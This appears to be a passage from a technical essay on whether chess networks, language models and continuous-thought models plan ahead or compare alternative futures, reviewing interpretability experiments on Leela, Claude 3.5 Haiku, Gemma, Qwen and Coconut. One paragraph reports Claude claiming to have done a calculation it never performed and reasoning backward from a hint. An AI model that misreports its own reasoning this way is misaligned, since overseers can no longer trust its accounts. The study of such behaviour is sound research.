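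It is less certain that look-ahead produced the correct answer at the intermediate layers. The researchers took puzzles where the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer and where patching had detected look-ahead. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. But in some of the remaining puzzles, the move may have ranked first for simpler reasons, such as a tendency to rank checks and captures highly.

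To find what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used standard chess concepts, such as the safety of one's own king, to measure which moves each layer favors. The late layers shift toward safe play. The researchers then edited the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the separate collection.

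Look-ahead without outcome scores explains these results better than outcome comparison does. Leela has a line that ends in a win, but a general preference for safety determines its move. This preference makes sense on average because giving up a piece usually loses. Like PlanDiv's default score, it can be a good guide without predicting where a particular line leads.

However, the results don't establish that Leela had two lines to choose between. Sandmann and colleagues looked for the continuation of the correct move, but didn't test whether Leela also represents a continuation of the quiet move it plays. Leela may have compared one line with a single move. The safety preference could also be a crude evaluation of outcomes, because the researchers define it by how a move changes the threats on the board, which is a property of the position one move later. They checked whether the preference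 merely reflects a tendency to avoid captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explains only part of the effect.

The logit lens alone also can't show that Leela refines a single plan. In one puzzle, its preferred move changes in a way that could look like refinement, from greedy captures in the early layers to forcing checks by layer 9, a rook move at layer 12 and finally the correct knight sacrifice. But each layer's reading includes a probability for every legal move, so a new top move means that the ranking has shifted. To show refinement, researchers would need to find a signal that marks a fault in one plan and causes the network to replace it with the next.

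### Learning the result of someone else's comparison

Leela's training offers a simple explanation for why its choices often resemble the result of a comparison. The search results it learned to match were visit counts. If the search visited move $a$ in position $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times, the training target for that move and the loss for the position are

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}, \qquad L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

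where $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy head gives to the move. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the shares of visits.

A chess network's policy head can reproduce the result of comparing lines of play without making the comparison itself. Suppose a search makes 800 visits, with 480 to move A, 240 to move B and 80 to other moves. The policy head is then trained to give 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to the rest. The search favored A after following many lines and averaging the values at their ends, but the training targets include neither the lines nor the values. A network that recognizes the type of position and recalls that such moves usually get 60% and 30% would therefore have the same loss as one that works out both lines.

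This also affects how we should interpret a network that splits its probability evenly between two moves. Suppose Leela can't tell a set of positions apart. In half of them the search gives move A 90% of its visits and move B 10%, and in the other half it does the reverse. The loss is lowest if Leela gives each move 50% every time. An even split can therefore reflect uncertainty about which move the search would favor, even if Leela hasn't found two equally good lines. Some of Cruz's puzzles may be examples of this, because Lichess builds its puzzles around one winning move, so the other line is usually worse.

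Forgotten puzzles show where Leela's policy head fails to imitate the search it was trained on. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on each puzzle to see what the training target would have been. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, while the policy head gave that move a median probability of 15.9%. These positions probably never occurred in training, so Leela had to generalize to them, and it still preferred safe moves where they were wrong. A network that had learned to compare lines by their outcomes might have generalized better, though it could fail in the same positions if it evaluated those outcomes poorly.

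The researchers also let the engine search normally from these positions, varying the limit on how many positions it could examine. They ran it once with Leela's usual policy and once with the policy read from the second-to-last layer, before the final layer's shift toward safety.

| Positions the search may examine | Forgotten puzzles solved, usual policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, second-to-last layer |
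|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

When the search is limited to one position, the engine plays the policy's first choice. With eight positions, it solves more than half of the puzzles that Leela gets wrong without search. The external search has the network evaluate positions further along each line, and those values change which move ranks first. If Leela already did this well within its layers, such a small search should have corrected fewer of its mistakes.

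### Which position the value head evaluates

The search gets those values from Leela's value head, the most obvious candidate for an internal evaluator. The value head reads the final activations of all 64 squares, but it runs once per pass and evaluates only the input position. To evaluate the position after a sacrifice, the search program has to make the sacrifice on its own copy of the board and run the whole network again.

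Sandmann and colleagues found that in forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning before the move and a 75.6% chance after the correct move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The value head could therefore nearly always have corrected Leela's choice, but it evaluates the position after the correct move only when that position is given to the network as input.

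Jenner and colleagues note that Leela generally plays better when a program tries every legal move and evaluates the resulting positions with the value head than when the program follows the policy head. This also suggests that the policy doesn't fully capture the evaluations the value head would give one move later.

The value of the present position might still come from an internal look at the positions that could follow. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether it agrees with the average over the next moves,

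$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_m p(m)\,V(s_m),$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$ and $V$ is the value head's reading, always from the same player's point of view. For the chance of winning in forgotten puzzles, this average is 23.0%, close to the direct reading of 21.6%. The correct move contributes more than half of it, because Leela gives that move an average probability of 16.9% and a win is likely once it is on the board.

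This agreement doesn't show that the value head calculates the average. The value and policy heads share layers and learned from the same games, so their outputs could agree even if neither head uses the other's. The low figure does suggest that the value head isn't taking the best of the available futures. If it were, its estimated chance of winning should be around 75%, the value after the correct move. The players in the training games used search to choose their moves and would usually have found the sacrifice, so the higher figure would also have been the better prediction.

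Leela could also evaluate the ends of lines outside the value head. Lin and colleagues found features in BT4's last layer that mark high and low values, but these are active on every square of boards that the network evaluates as nearly won or nearly lost. They describe the position as a whole rather than a particular line.

Researchers could search for such scores directly, starting with Cruz's two-line puzzles. They would play out each line for three moves, run Leela on the resulting position and record the value head's output. They could then train a probe to predict both outputs from Leela's activations in the original position, and check whether it does better than a probe trained on the raw board. If it did, they could edit the value that the probe finds for one line, without changing that line's moves, and see whether Leela's choice shifts to the other line.

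## Whether language models choose between words planned in advance

Before a language model writes each token, its last layer scores every token in its vocabulary, much as Leela's policy head scores every legal move. Those scores rank candidates only for the next token. A rhyming couplet can show whether a model also chooses among words it will write later, because the second line has to end with a rhyme and the earlier words in the line have to lead up to it.

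### The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyming word only near the end of the second line.

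The researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a simplified stand-in for the network's feed-forward parts. Like the replacement layers for BT4, it describes their output as a sum of features, in this case 30 million. The researchers traced back from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. Some important ones, including features for "rabbit" and for "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

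When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The words before the ending also changed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that with "rabbit" suppressed, the line ended in "a powerful habit" and no longer contained the comparison with a starving animal. The features at the line break therefore affect the words before the rhyme, as both published definitions of planning require.

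*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes two further tests from the same work. In the first, the researchers suppressed both words and injected "green" at one token of the text at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. In the second, they injected a planned word into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The first test used only one poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

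### Whether "habit" was a rival to "rabbit"

The "habit" features were active at the line break before the researchers suppressed any features, which is the best reason to think that the model held both "rabbit" and "habit" at once. Anthropic also calls "habit" a different planned rhyme, which fits this reading.

But the model could also have found "habit" only when it reached the end of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break leaves the first line in place, so the model can still use "grab it" to find a rhyme. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, seems to do this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" after the same first line, and that its features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. In Claude's case, the words before "habit" also changed, which counts against this explanation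 but doesn't rule it out, since many nouns could follow "a powerful".

Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, without injecting a third word, would help show whether the model had planned both. Suppose the model ends its line with "habit" 60% of the time when researchers suppress only "rabbit". Suppressing "habit" as well should lower that figure sharply if the model had already planned the word as an alternative, but should leave it near 60% if the model finds the word only at the end of the line. Researchers could also suppress "habit" alone to test whether the two words compete. If they inhibit each other, the "rabbit" features should become more active.

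Even if both words were candidates, the model might not have scored them by the lines they would lead to. Each word's activation could serve as a score, and changing it changes the choice, but the activation may reflect only how well the word fits the sound of "grab it" and the subject of carrots. With invented numbers, both words might get 2 points for sound, while "rabbit" gets 1.5 for subject and "habit" gets 0.5. A softmax over the totals of 3.5 and 2.5 would favor "rabbit" by 73% to 27%, although neither total depends on how the second line would turn out.

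A model that compared futures would score each ending by the line it leads to. If $q(x,w)$ is the quality of a line made of the words $x$ followed by the ending $w$, the score would be

$$V(w) = \max_x q(x,w).$$

A model that scored each word by the best line it could foresee ending in that word would choose "habit" over "rabbit" if those lines were worth 8 and 6, even though a rabbit suits the carrot better. Anthropic's interventions can't distinguish this kind of score from one based on how well the word itself fits the context, because they changed the strength of the words directly. Edits to the Sokoban path channels had the same limitation.

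The "green" result is some evidence that the model does not evaluate whole lines before choosing an ending. An ending that doesn't rhyme makes the couplet worse, so a model that evaluated the line each ending would produce might have rejected "green". However, the researchers may have injected "green" too strongly for any evaluation to override it, and Jacopin notes that they did not document the strength they used.

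A planned word is also not a full candidate future, because a candidate future includes a predicted result. The planned word only fixes the line's ending and makes some earlier words more suitable than others. A language model acts by writing, so a plan to end on "rabbit" predicts at most a line that ends on "rabbit", which restates the plan. It includes no estimate of whether the line would make sense or read well, and a comparison of two endings would need that estimate. The equivalent in Sokoban would be a marked target square with no route leading to it.

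### Criteria for telling planning from improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* distinguishes planning from improvising with two tests on individual features. It finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, another tool that breaks a network's activations into parts with recognizable meanings. When feature $f$ in layer $l$ is active, it adds a direction $W_l[f]$ to the activations. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write token $y_m$.

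- **Future-token encoding:** $y_m$ is among the $K$ tokens that the feature's direction promotes most.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting $\alpha W_l[f]$ at an earlier position changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

A feature that passes both tests counts as planning. If a feature encodes the future token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears, it counts as improvisation. The study leaves a case unclassified if the future token already appears in the prompt, or if the suppression makes the model write nonsense.

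Testing every feature would take too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so 100 tokens of text would require about 42 million tests (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The procedure therefore starts by looking for the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original next-token prediction when all other features are off. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position. It then groups those that encode the same future token at the same place and suppresses each group as a whole. When a group passes, the procedure works backward to find the earliest position where the plan was active.

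On the carrot couplet, no feature in Gemma passed both tests. The researchers also ran the procedure on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solves. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One planning task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

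The base version of Gemma, which has no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. One of its failures is the closest case in this study to a choice between two plans. The task was to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The instruction-tuned model had features for the "2" in $(n+2)$ and wrote the right formula. The base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote $1+2(n-1)$. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the right formula. They describe this as two competing plans.

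However, the wrong formula contains both a 2 and a minus sign, so both sets of features could belong to a single plan for that formula, just as two directions on one Sokoban square can belong to a single plan. In that case, suppressing the minus sign would have disrupted that plan and led the model to a different formula, whether or not it had already represented that other formula. The experiment also didn't look for anything that scored the two alternatives.

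The criteria also require $y_m$ to be a token the model goes on to write. If a run ends in "rabbit", the procedure doesn't test whether the model also represented "habit" and then dropped it. The Sokoban probes that learned from the agent's later moves had the same limitation.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used a simpler task, in which a noun determines the word before it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely in cases where the model had failed.

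This is good evidence that a word the model has yet to write can affect an earlier one, but the experiment tested for only one noun at a time. A description that fits both an accountant and a bookkeeper would test choice more directly, because the two nouns take different articles. Given the first lines of 985 couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time. They often planned the rhyme in advance, but the study found little evidence that it affected the words before it.

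### Where models keep the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes what a probe can read from what the model uses. A position has a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. A position is a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a run with a different rhyme redirects the line toward that rhyme.

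Ma and Rui examined 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme word clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

The causal test used five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "dark" and one ending in "night", with 20 completions sampled for each pair. Activations were patched in every layer at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the new line rhymed with the word from the other run.

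| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break, although a probe could also read it there in the 12-billion-parameter version. When Ma and Rui patched one layer of the larger model at a time, the effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The effect at the last word fell around layer 30, as the effect at the line break rose. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Passing the other rhyme through those five heads alone redirected 57% of the lines, about 90% of the peak effect.

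A model without a planning site at the line break could still plan, because it can attend to the last word of the first line from every later token. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to Ma and Rui, the paper places the planning site at that last word in most of these models. But patching at the last word is a weak test of planning, because replacing "dark" with "night" changes the word that the second line has to rhyme with. Even a model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line should then choose a different one.

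The result for Gemma-3-27B avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the model has chosen a word. Ma and Rui counted any line that rhymed with the new word. After they patched in "night", for example, one line ended with "a strange and eerie light". The line break might encode only a requirement to rhyme with "night", which "light", "sight" and many other words would satisfy. Such a requirement is even less like a candidate future than a chosen word is.

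Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end. In another test, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

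Interventions worked only right before the rhyme word, or one token earlier in one setup. Random features also had their largest effect there, so an effect at a single position isn't enough to identify a plan. The Claude result was informative because its effective position came several words before the rhyme. Jacopin treats the difference as limiting how far the Claude result extends, not refuting it, since these models are small and the study found its features by a different method.

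### A written plan in noughts and crosses

A model can also write its plans down before it acts. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe, rewarding legal moves, good moves and a correct answer format. Their reinforcement learning method samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Training therefore compares answers, but as with Leela, the trained model does not necessarily do so. The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose the best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% afterward.

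The model writes out some reasoning before each move, and this sometimes includes a conditional plan. One such plan was for O in this position:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | O | O | X |
| **Middle** | X | X | empty |
| **Bottom** | empty | O | X |

The model wrote that if O took the empty square in the middle row, X would have to block in the center, so O could force a win. But X already holds the center, and O cannot win. If O takes the middle row's empty square, X completes a diagonal at the bottom left. If O takes the bottom left, X completes the middle row. Nagar and Tan rate the model's move as optimal, but both available moves lose equally fast, so either would have counted as optimal.

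The written plan has the form of look-ahead, with a move, a reply and a predicted result. It includes only one move for O, so even an accurate version wouldn't compare alternatives. To do that, the model would also have to work out what follows from playing the bottom-left square.

Nagar and Tan used probes to look for signs of strategy in the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.000 both before and after training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat that the player must block, scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after.

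The model's play had improved greatly while this score stayed flat, so the researchers attribute the improvement to better use of information already explicit in the prompt. Their explanation has some support, because the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time when they rotated or mirrored a board.

Nagar and Tan also used activation patching on 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece. Copying activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This locates the decision in the late layers when the model gives its answer, but doesn't show how the model reached that decision.

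These results don't rule out look-ahead. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the probes could not detect anything the model computed while writing its reasoning, and a score of 0.68 means that some strategic information was present from the start. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model was comparing moves, because the labels, much like the output of Leela's value head, describe the situation on the board as a whole rather than the relative prospects of different moves.

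### Comparisons in writing and inside the network

*What's the plan?* calls planning explicit when the model's output contains the plan, and implicit when only the hidden activations do. Comparison can also be explicit or implicit. A model might compare two options across many written sentences, or within a forward pass, which is a single run through its layers to produce one token.

A written comparison is much easier to check. Suppose a model writes that route A is worth 9.6 and route B is worth 14.2, and then chooses B. To test whether the scores matter, a researcher could change 14.2 to 8.2 in the text, adjust the predicted reward to match, and let the model continue. If it now chooses A, the written scores control the choice, and the model and its text together compare futures. This wouldn't show that any single forward pass represented both routes, because the model may only need to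 read two numbers and pick the larger to make its choice.

If the model still chooses B, the written comparison may be a justification for a choice it had already made. Anthropic's researchers found similar written reasoning when they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint to steps that would lead there. The mistakes in the noughts-and-crosses plan don't show that the model ignored the plan, since a model can follow a bad argument. Editing the plan to recommend the other square would better test whether the model follows it.

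A language model might weigh alternatives without writing them down, even when its text mentions only one option. Researchers cannot establish this from the text and would need evidence of comparison within a forward pass. To get it, they would have to change an ending's predicted result in the activations without changing the planned word, whereas the rhyme experiments changed the word itself. This test would be even harder in models that reason in continuous vectors, because their intermediate steps leave no text to read or edit.

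## Whether continuous thoughts hold several paths at once

A language model that reasons in writing has to pick one token at each step, even when two continuations look equally good. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a training method that removes this requirement. At each reasoning step, the model uses the hidden vector from its last layer, called a continuous thought, directly as the next input instead of turning it into a token. After a set number of continuous thoughts, the model writes its answer in text.

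Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) note in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* that choosing one token from a vocabulary of $v$ tokens conveys at most $\log_2 v$ bits, or about 16 bits for 50,000 tokens, while the capacity of a vector grows with its length. If every place in a maze has its own vector, the sum of two of them, called a superposition, resembles both, so a single thought could record that a search has reached both places.

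### A thought that marks every reachable node

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a transformer could search this way. In their task, the network is given a list of one-way connections (edges) between points (nodes), a starting node and two candidate destinations. Exactly one candidate can be reached from the start, and the network has to output that one.

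They prove that two layers are enough if the number of thoughts exceeds the longest distance between connected nodes. The best known result for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. In their construction, each node $v$ has a vector $u_v$ of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable within $c$ steps, thought number $c$ is

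$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

The first layer copies the start and end node of each edge to one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose start node it already contains and adds the end nodes of those edges. A filter then removes other nodes with small weights and makes the remaining weights equal.

An example graph has six nodes and the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D and E→D. The search starts at R, and the candidates are D and E.

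| | R | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thought 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thought 2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |

To choose an answer, the network measures how much thought 2 overlaps with the vectors for D and E. The overlap is 0.447 for D and 0 for E, so it answers D.

Strictly, the thought holds nodes, not paths. Two paths lead to C, one through A and one through B, but C appears only once. Thought 2 would be the same if one of the two edges into C were missing. The network could in principle recover a path from the earlier thoughts and the list of edges, but the construction never does.

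### What the trained network's thoughts contained

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network from scratch to use continuous thoughts on questions that take three or four steps. It answered almost all of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks of the same size that reasoned in writing or answered directly got about 75%, and a 12-layer network that reasoned in writing got 83%.

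They measured the overlap between each thought and each node's vector. At thought $i$, nodes within $i$ steps of the start had much higher overlaps than more distant nodes. Among these, the overlap was higher for frontier nodes, which are exactly $i$ steps away, and highest for "optimal" nodes, which are the frontier nodes on the path to the right answer. Attention in the second layer followed the same order. The table shows the average attention score for each group of edges. The reachable group includes the frontier group, which includes the optimal one.

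| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The difference between the first two rows fits the construction, although it shrinks by step 4. The rest of the table does not match the construction's equal weights, because by step 4 the optimal edges get more than three times the frontier average.

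Overlaps and attention scores are correlational evidence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes a useful control, a model that has the same thought positions and training schedule but does not feed its hidden vectors back into later thoughts. If that model produced the same patterns, those patterns would not be enough to show that the search depends on the feedback.

### Why training leaves weight on several paths

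During training, the network saw only one correct path per question, so it is surprising that its thoughts include the alternatives. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified network that has no equalizing filter. If the current thought gives node $u$ the weight $\lambda_u$, the next thought gives node $v$ the weight

$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u,$$

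where the sum runs over the edges into $v$, and $\mu$ is how strongly the thought attends to edges that start from its own nodes. With $\mu = 1$, thought 1 in the six-node graph has equal weights on R, A and B. In thought 2, the weights on R, A, B, C and D are in the proportion 1:2:2:2:1. C gets twice as much as D because two edges lead to it.

During training, a softmax turns these weights into probabilities for the next node, so a large $\mu$ exaggerates the difference. If thought 1 has weights of 0.577, C is 1.8 times as probable as D when $\mu$ is 1, and about 320 times as probable when $\mu$ is 10. A network with a very large $\mu$ would in effect keep only C.

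What keeps $\mu$ small is that training changes it at a rate proportional to

$$d^* - F(\mu).$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of edges from nodes already reached to the next node on the demonstrated path. $F(\mu)$ is the average of this edge count over all nodes, weighted by the network's own predictions, and it rises with $\mu$. Suppose the demonstrated path goes from R through B to D, so $d^* = 1$. In this graph, $F$ starts at 0.79 and reaches 1 when $\mu$ is about 0.89. Training stops increasing $\mu$ there, with C about 1.7 times as probable as D, because a larger $\mu$ would make C more probable and D less probable. If the demonstrated path went to C instead, $\mu$ would keep growing, since no node has more edges leading to it than C.

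In a full two-layer network, the researchers tracked the gap in attention between frontier edges and other edges. The gap rose for about 125 passes through the data and then leveled off, as the theory predicts. After training with up to two thoughts, the network also extended the frontier correctly in a third and fourth thought.

This account explains why several branches survive, but the weights it describes depend on how many edges lead to a node, not on what lies beyond it.

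### Where the alternatives disappear

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for alternative paths in language models with no extra training, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small networks trained from scratch with continuous thoughts.

The test of the untrained case used Soft Thinking, which feeds a model the average of many word vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave those words. It ran QwQ-32B on 500 mathematics problems and applied the logit lens at several layers to measure entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one word. The entropies were nearly the same as when the model reasoned in writing. Replacing the average with the vector for the most probable word also made almost no difference after the first few layers.

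However, those mixtures contained few alternatives to begin with. Their average entropy was 0.18, about the same as a mixture of 96% one word and 4% another. In a better test, the researchers gave another model, Pythia-1B, equal mixtures of randomly chosen words. The entropy dropped sharply in the last layers but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The drop developed gradually during pretraining. They conclude that pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting the single next word, teaches it to settle on one reading of a mixed input. The copy with random weights is a limited control, though, because an untrained network spreads its predictions widely for almost any input.

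The fine-tuned models did not use their continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested them on ProsQA, the logic puzzles that the graph questions above come from, and then removed the thoughts.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
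| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already dominant before the first continuous thought. The model apparently found the answer while reading the question, and the thoughts only carried it forward. This is a shortcut rather than a collapse, because the thoughts never held several paths that could narrow to one.

The networks trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts, which gave the most probability to the correct next node and a substantial share to its wrong neighbors. Without the thoughts, accuracy fell to 13.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates, perhaps because the networks named neither. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because removing the thoughts may have disrupted the networks' ability to answer at all, as well as their search.

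Pretraining on single words does not fully explain the difference between these models, because some of the small networks also learned to reason in writing before they learned to use continuous thoughts, and they still kept alternatives. Width also matters. Among networks with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0% with continuous thoughts and 30.9% without, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4% and 70.0%. The theoretical construction suggests why. It stores nodes in three separate parts of the vector, so it needs at least 120 numbers for the 40 tokens in this task, plus more for positions. A trained network could pack them more tightly, but networks with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer gained at most 2.9 points from continuous thoughts.

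Even in the networks trained from scratch, the readings do not settle whether a thought holds several paths at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several continuations. An ordinary language model meets that definition whenever it gives more than one next word a substantial probability. A more specific test would remove one node from a thought and check the next thought. In the six-node graph, deleting B from thought 1 should remove D from thought 2 but leave C, which the search can still reach through A. That result would show that the network extends each branch separately.

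### Training on several valid solutions

If continuous thoughts can hold several lines of reasoning, a model should benefit from training on more than one solution to each problem. Earlier in 2026, Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka tested this in *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, using 100,000 school mathematics problems with two to five valid solutions each. With the extra solutions, the score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned in writing rose from 36.2% to 40.3%. When the same model was trained with Coconut, its score fell from 18.6% to 16.1%. With CODI, which trains a model's hidden state to match that of a copy reasoning in writing, it fell from 24.8% to 24.1%.

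They suggest that CODI fails because it has to match a different hidden state for each solution, so it learns a blurry average of them. Suppose two solutions correspond to the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The best single match is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is also what a superposition of the two would look like. It works as a superposition rather than a blur only if the later layers can still recover both parts. The explanation does not cover Coconut, which does no such matching. They attribute Coconut's failure to a training schedule that gives weak guidance on intermediate steps.

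In a later study, *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 with CODI on several solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of 512 attempts was right. The share of problems solved went from 52.3% to 52.0% on arithmetic but rose from 28.4% to 37.0% on advanced mathematics. Single-attempt accuracy on the advanced problems fell from 3.8% to 3.5%. Extra solutions therefore widened the range of answers the model could produce without making it better at picking the right one, a choice made in the 512-attempt measure by a grader who knows the solution.

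### Reaching a destination and ranking routes

The networks trained from scratch probably keep several partial searches going, much as the Sokoban network grows several paths in parallel. This is evidence against single-plan refinement. But the final step in the reachability task only involves identifying which candidate the search has reached, so it tests very little of what the four conditions for comparison require.

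In the simplified network, a node's final score is its weight in the last thought times a constant, plus a bonus if the node is one of the two candidates. When the 1:2:2:2:1 thought is scaled to length 1, D has a weight of 0.27 and C has 0.53. With a constant of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, D scores 0.77, C scores 0.53 and E scores 0.5. D scores highest because it is both reachable and a candidate. The scores share a scale and determine the answer, but a higher score does not mean a better destination.

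Suppose both candidates, C and D, are reachable, and reaching C is worth 10 while reaching D is worth 15. Neither the original construction nor the simplified learned version can represent these values. The original gives both candidates a weight of 0.447, so the network has no basis for choosing between them. The learned version selects C because more edges lead to it.

The extra weight on optimal nodes looks more like an evaluation, but it could come from training, which taught the network to predict those nodes at every step. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a second network to predict a random frontier node instead. The second network was about as accurate and explored in a similar way, so imitation of the solution path may not be the full explanation, but the researchers leave the question open.

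The network may look ahead to the candidates, which appear in the question before the first thought. To test this, researchers could keep the graph the same and replace the reachable candidate with one on a different branch. If the extra weight moved to the new branch, that would show that a node's weight depends on where the node leads. Even then, the weight would only indicate that the node connects to a candidate, as activation from a target does in the Sokoban network. A node is "optimal" here if it lies on the way to the only right answer, so there is no second-best route to rank.

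One task in this literature does require ranking options by worth. In the Minimum Non-Negative Sum task, which Gozeten and colleagues introduced, the network must put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the possible sums are 2 and −2 after one number, and 3, 1, −1 and −3 after two. The eight possible totals are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, so the answer is 1.

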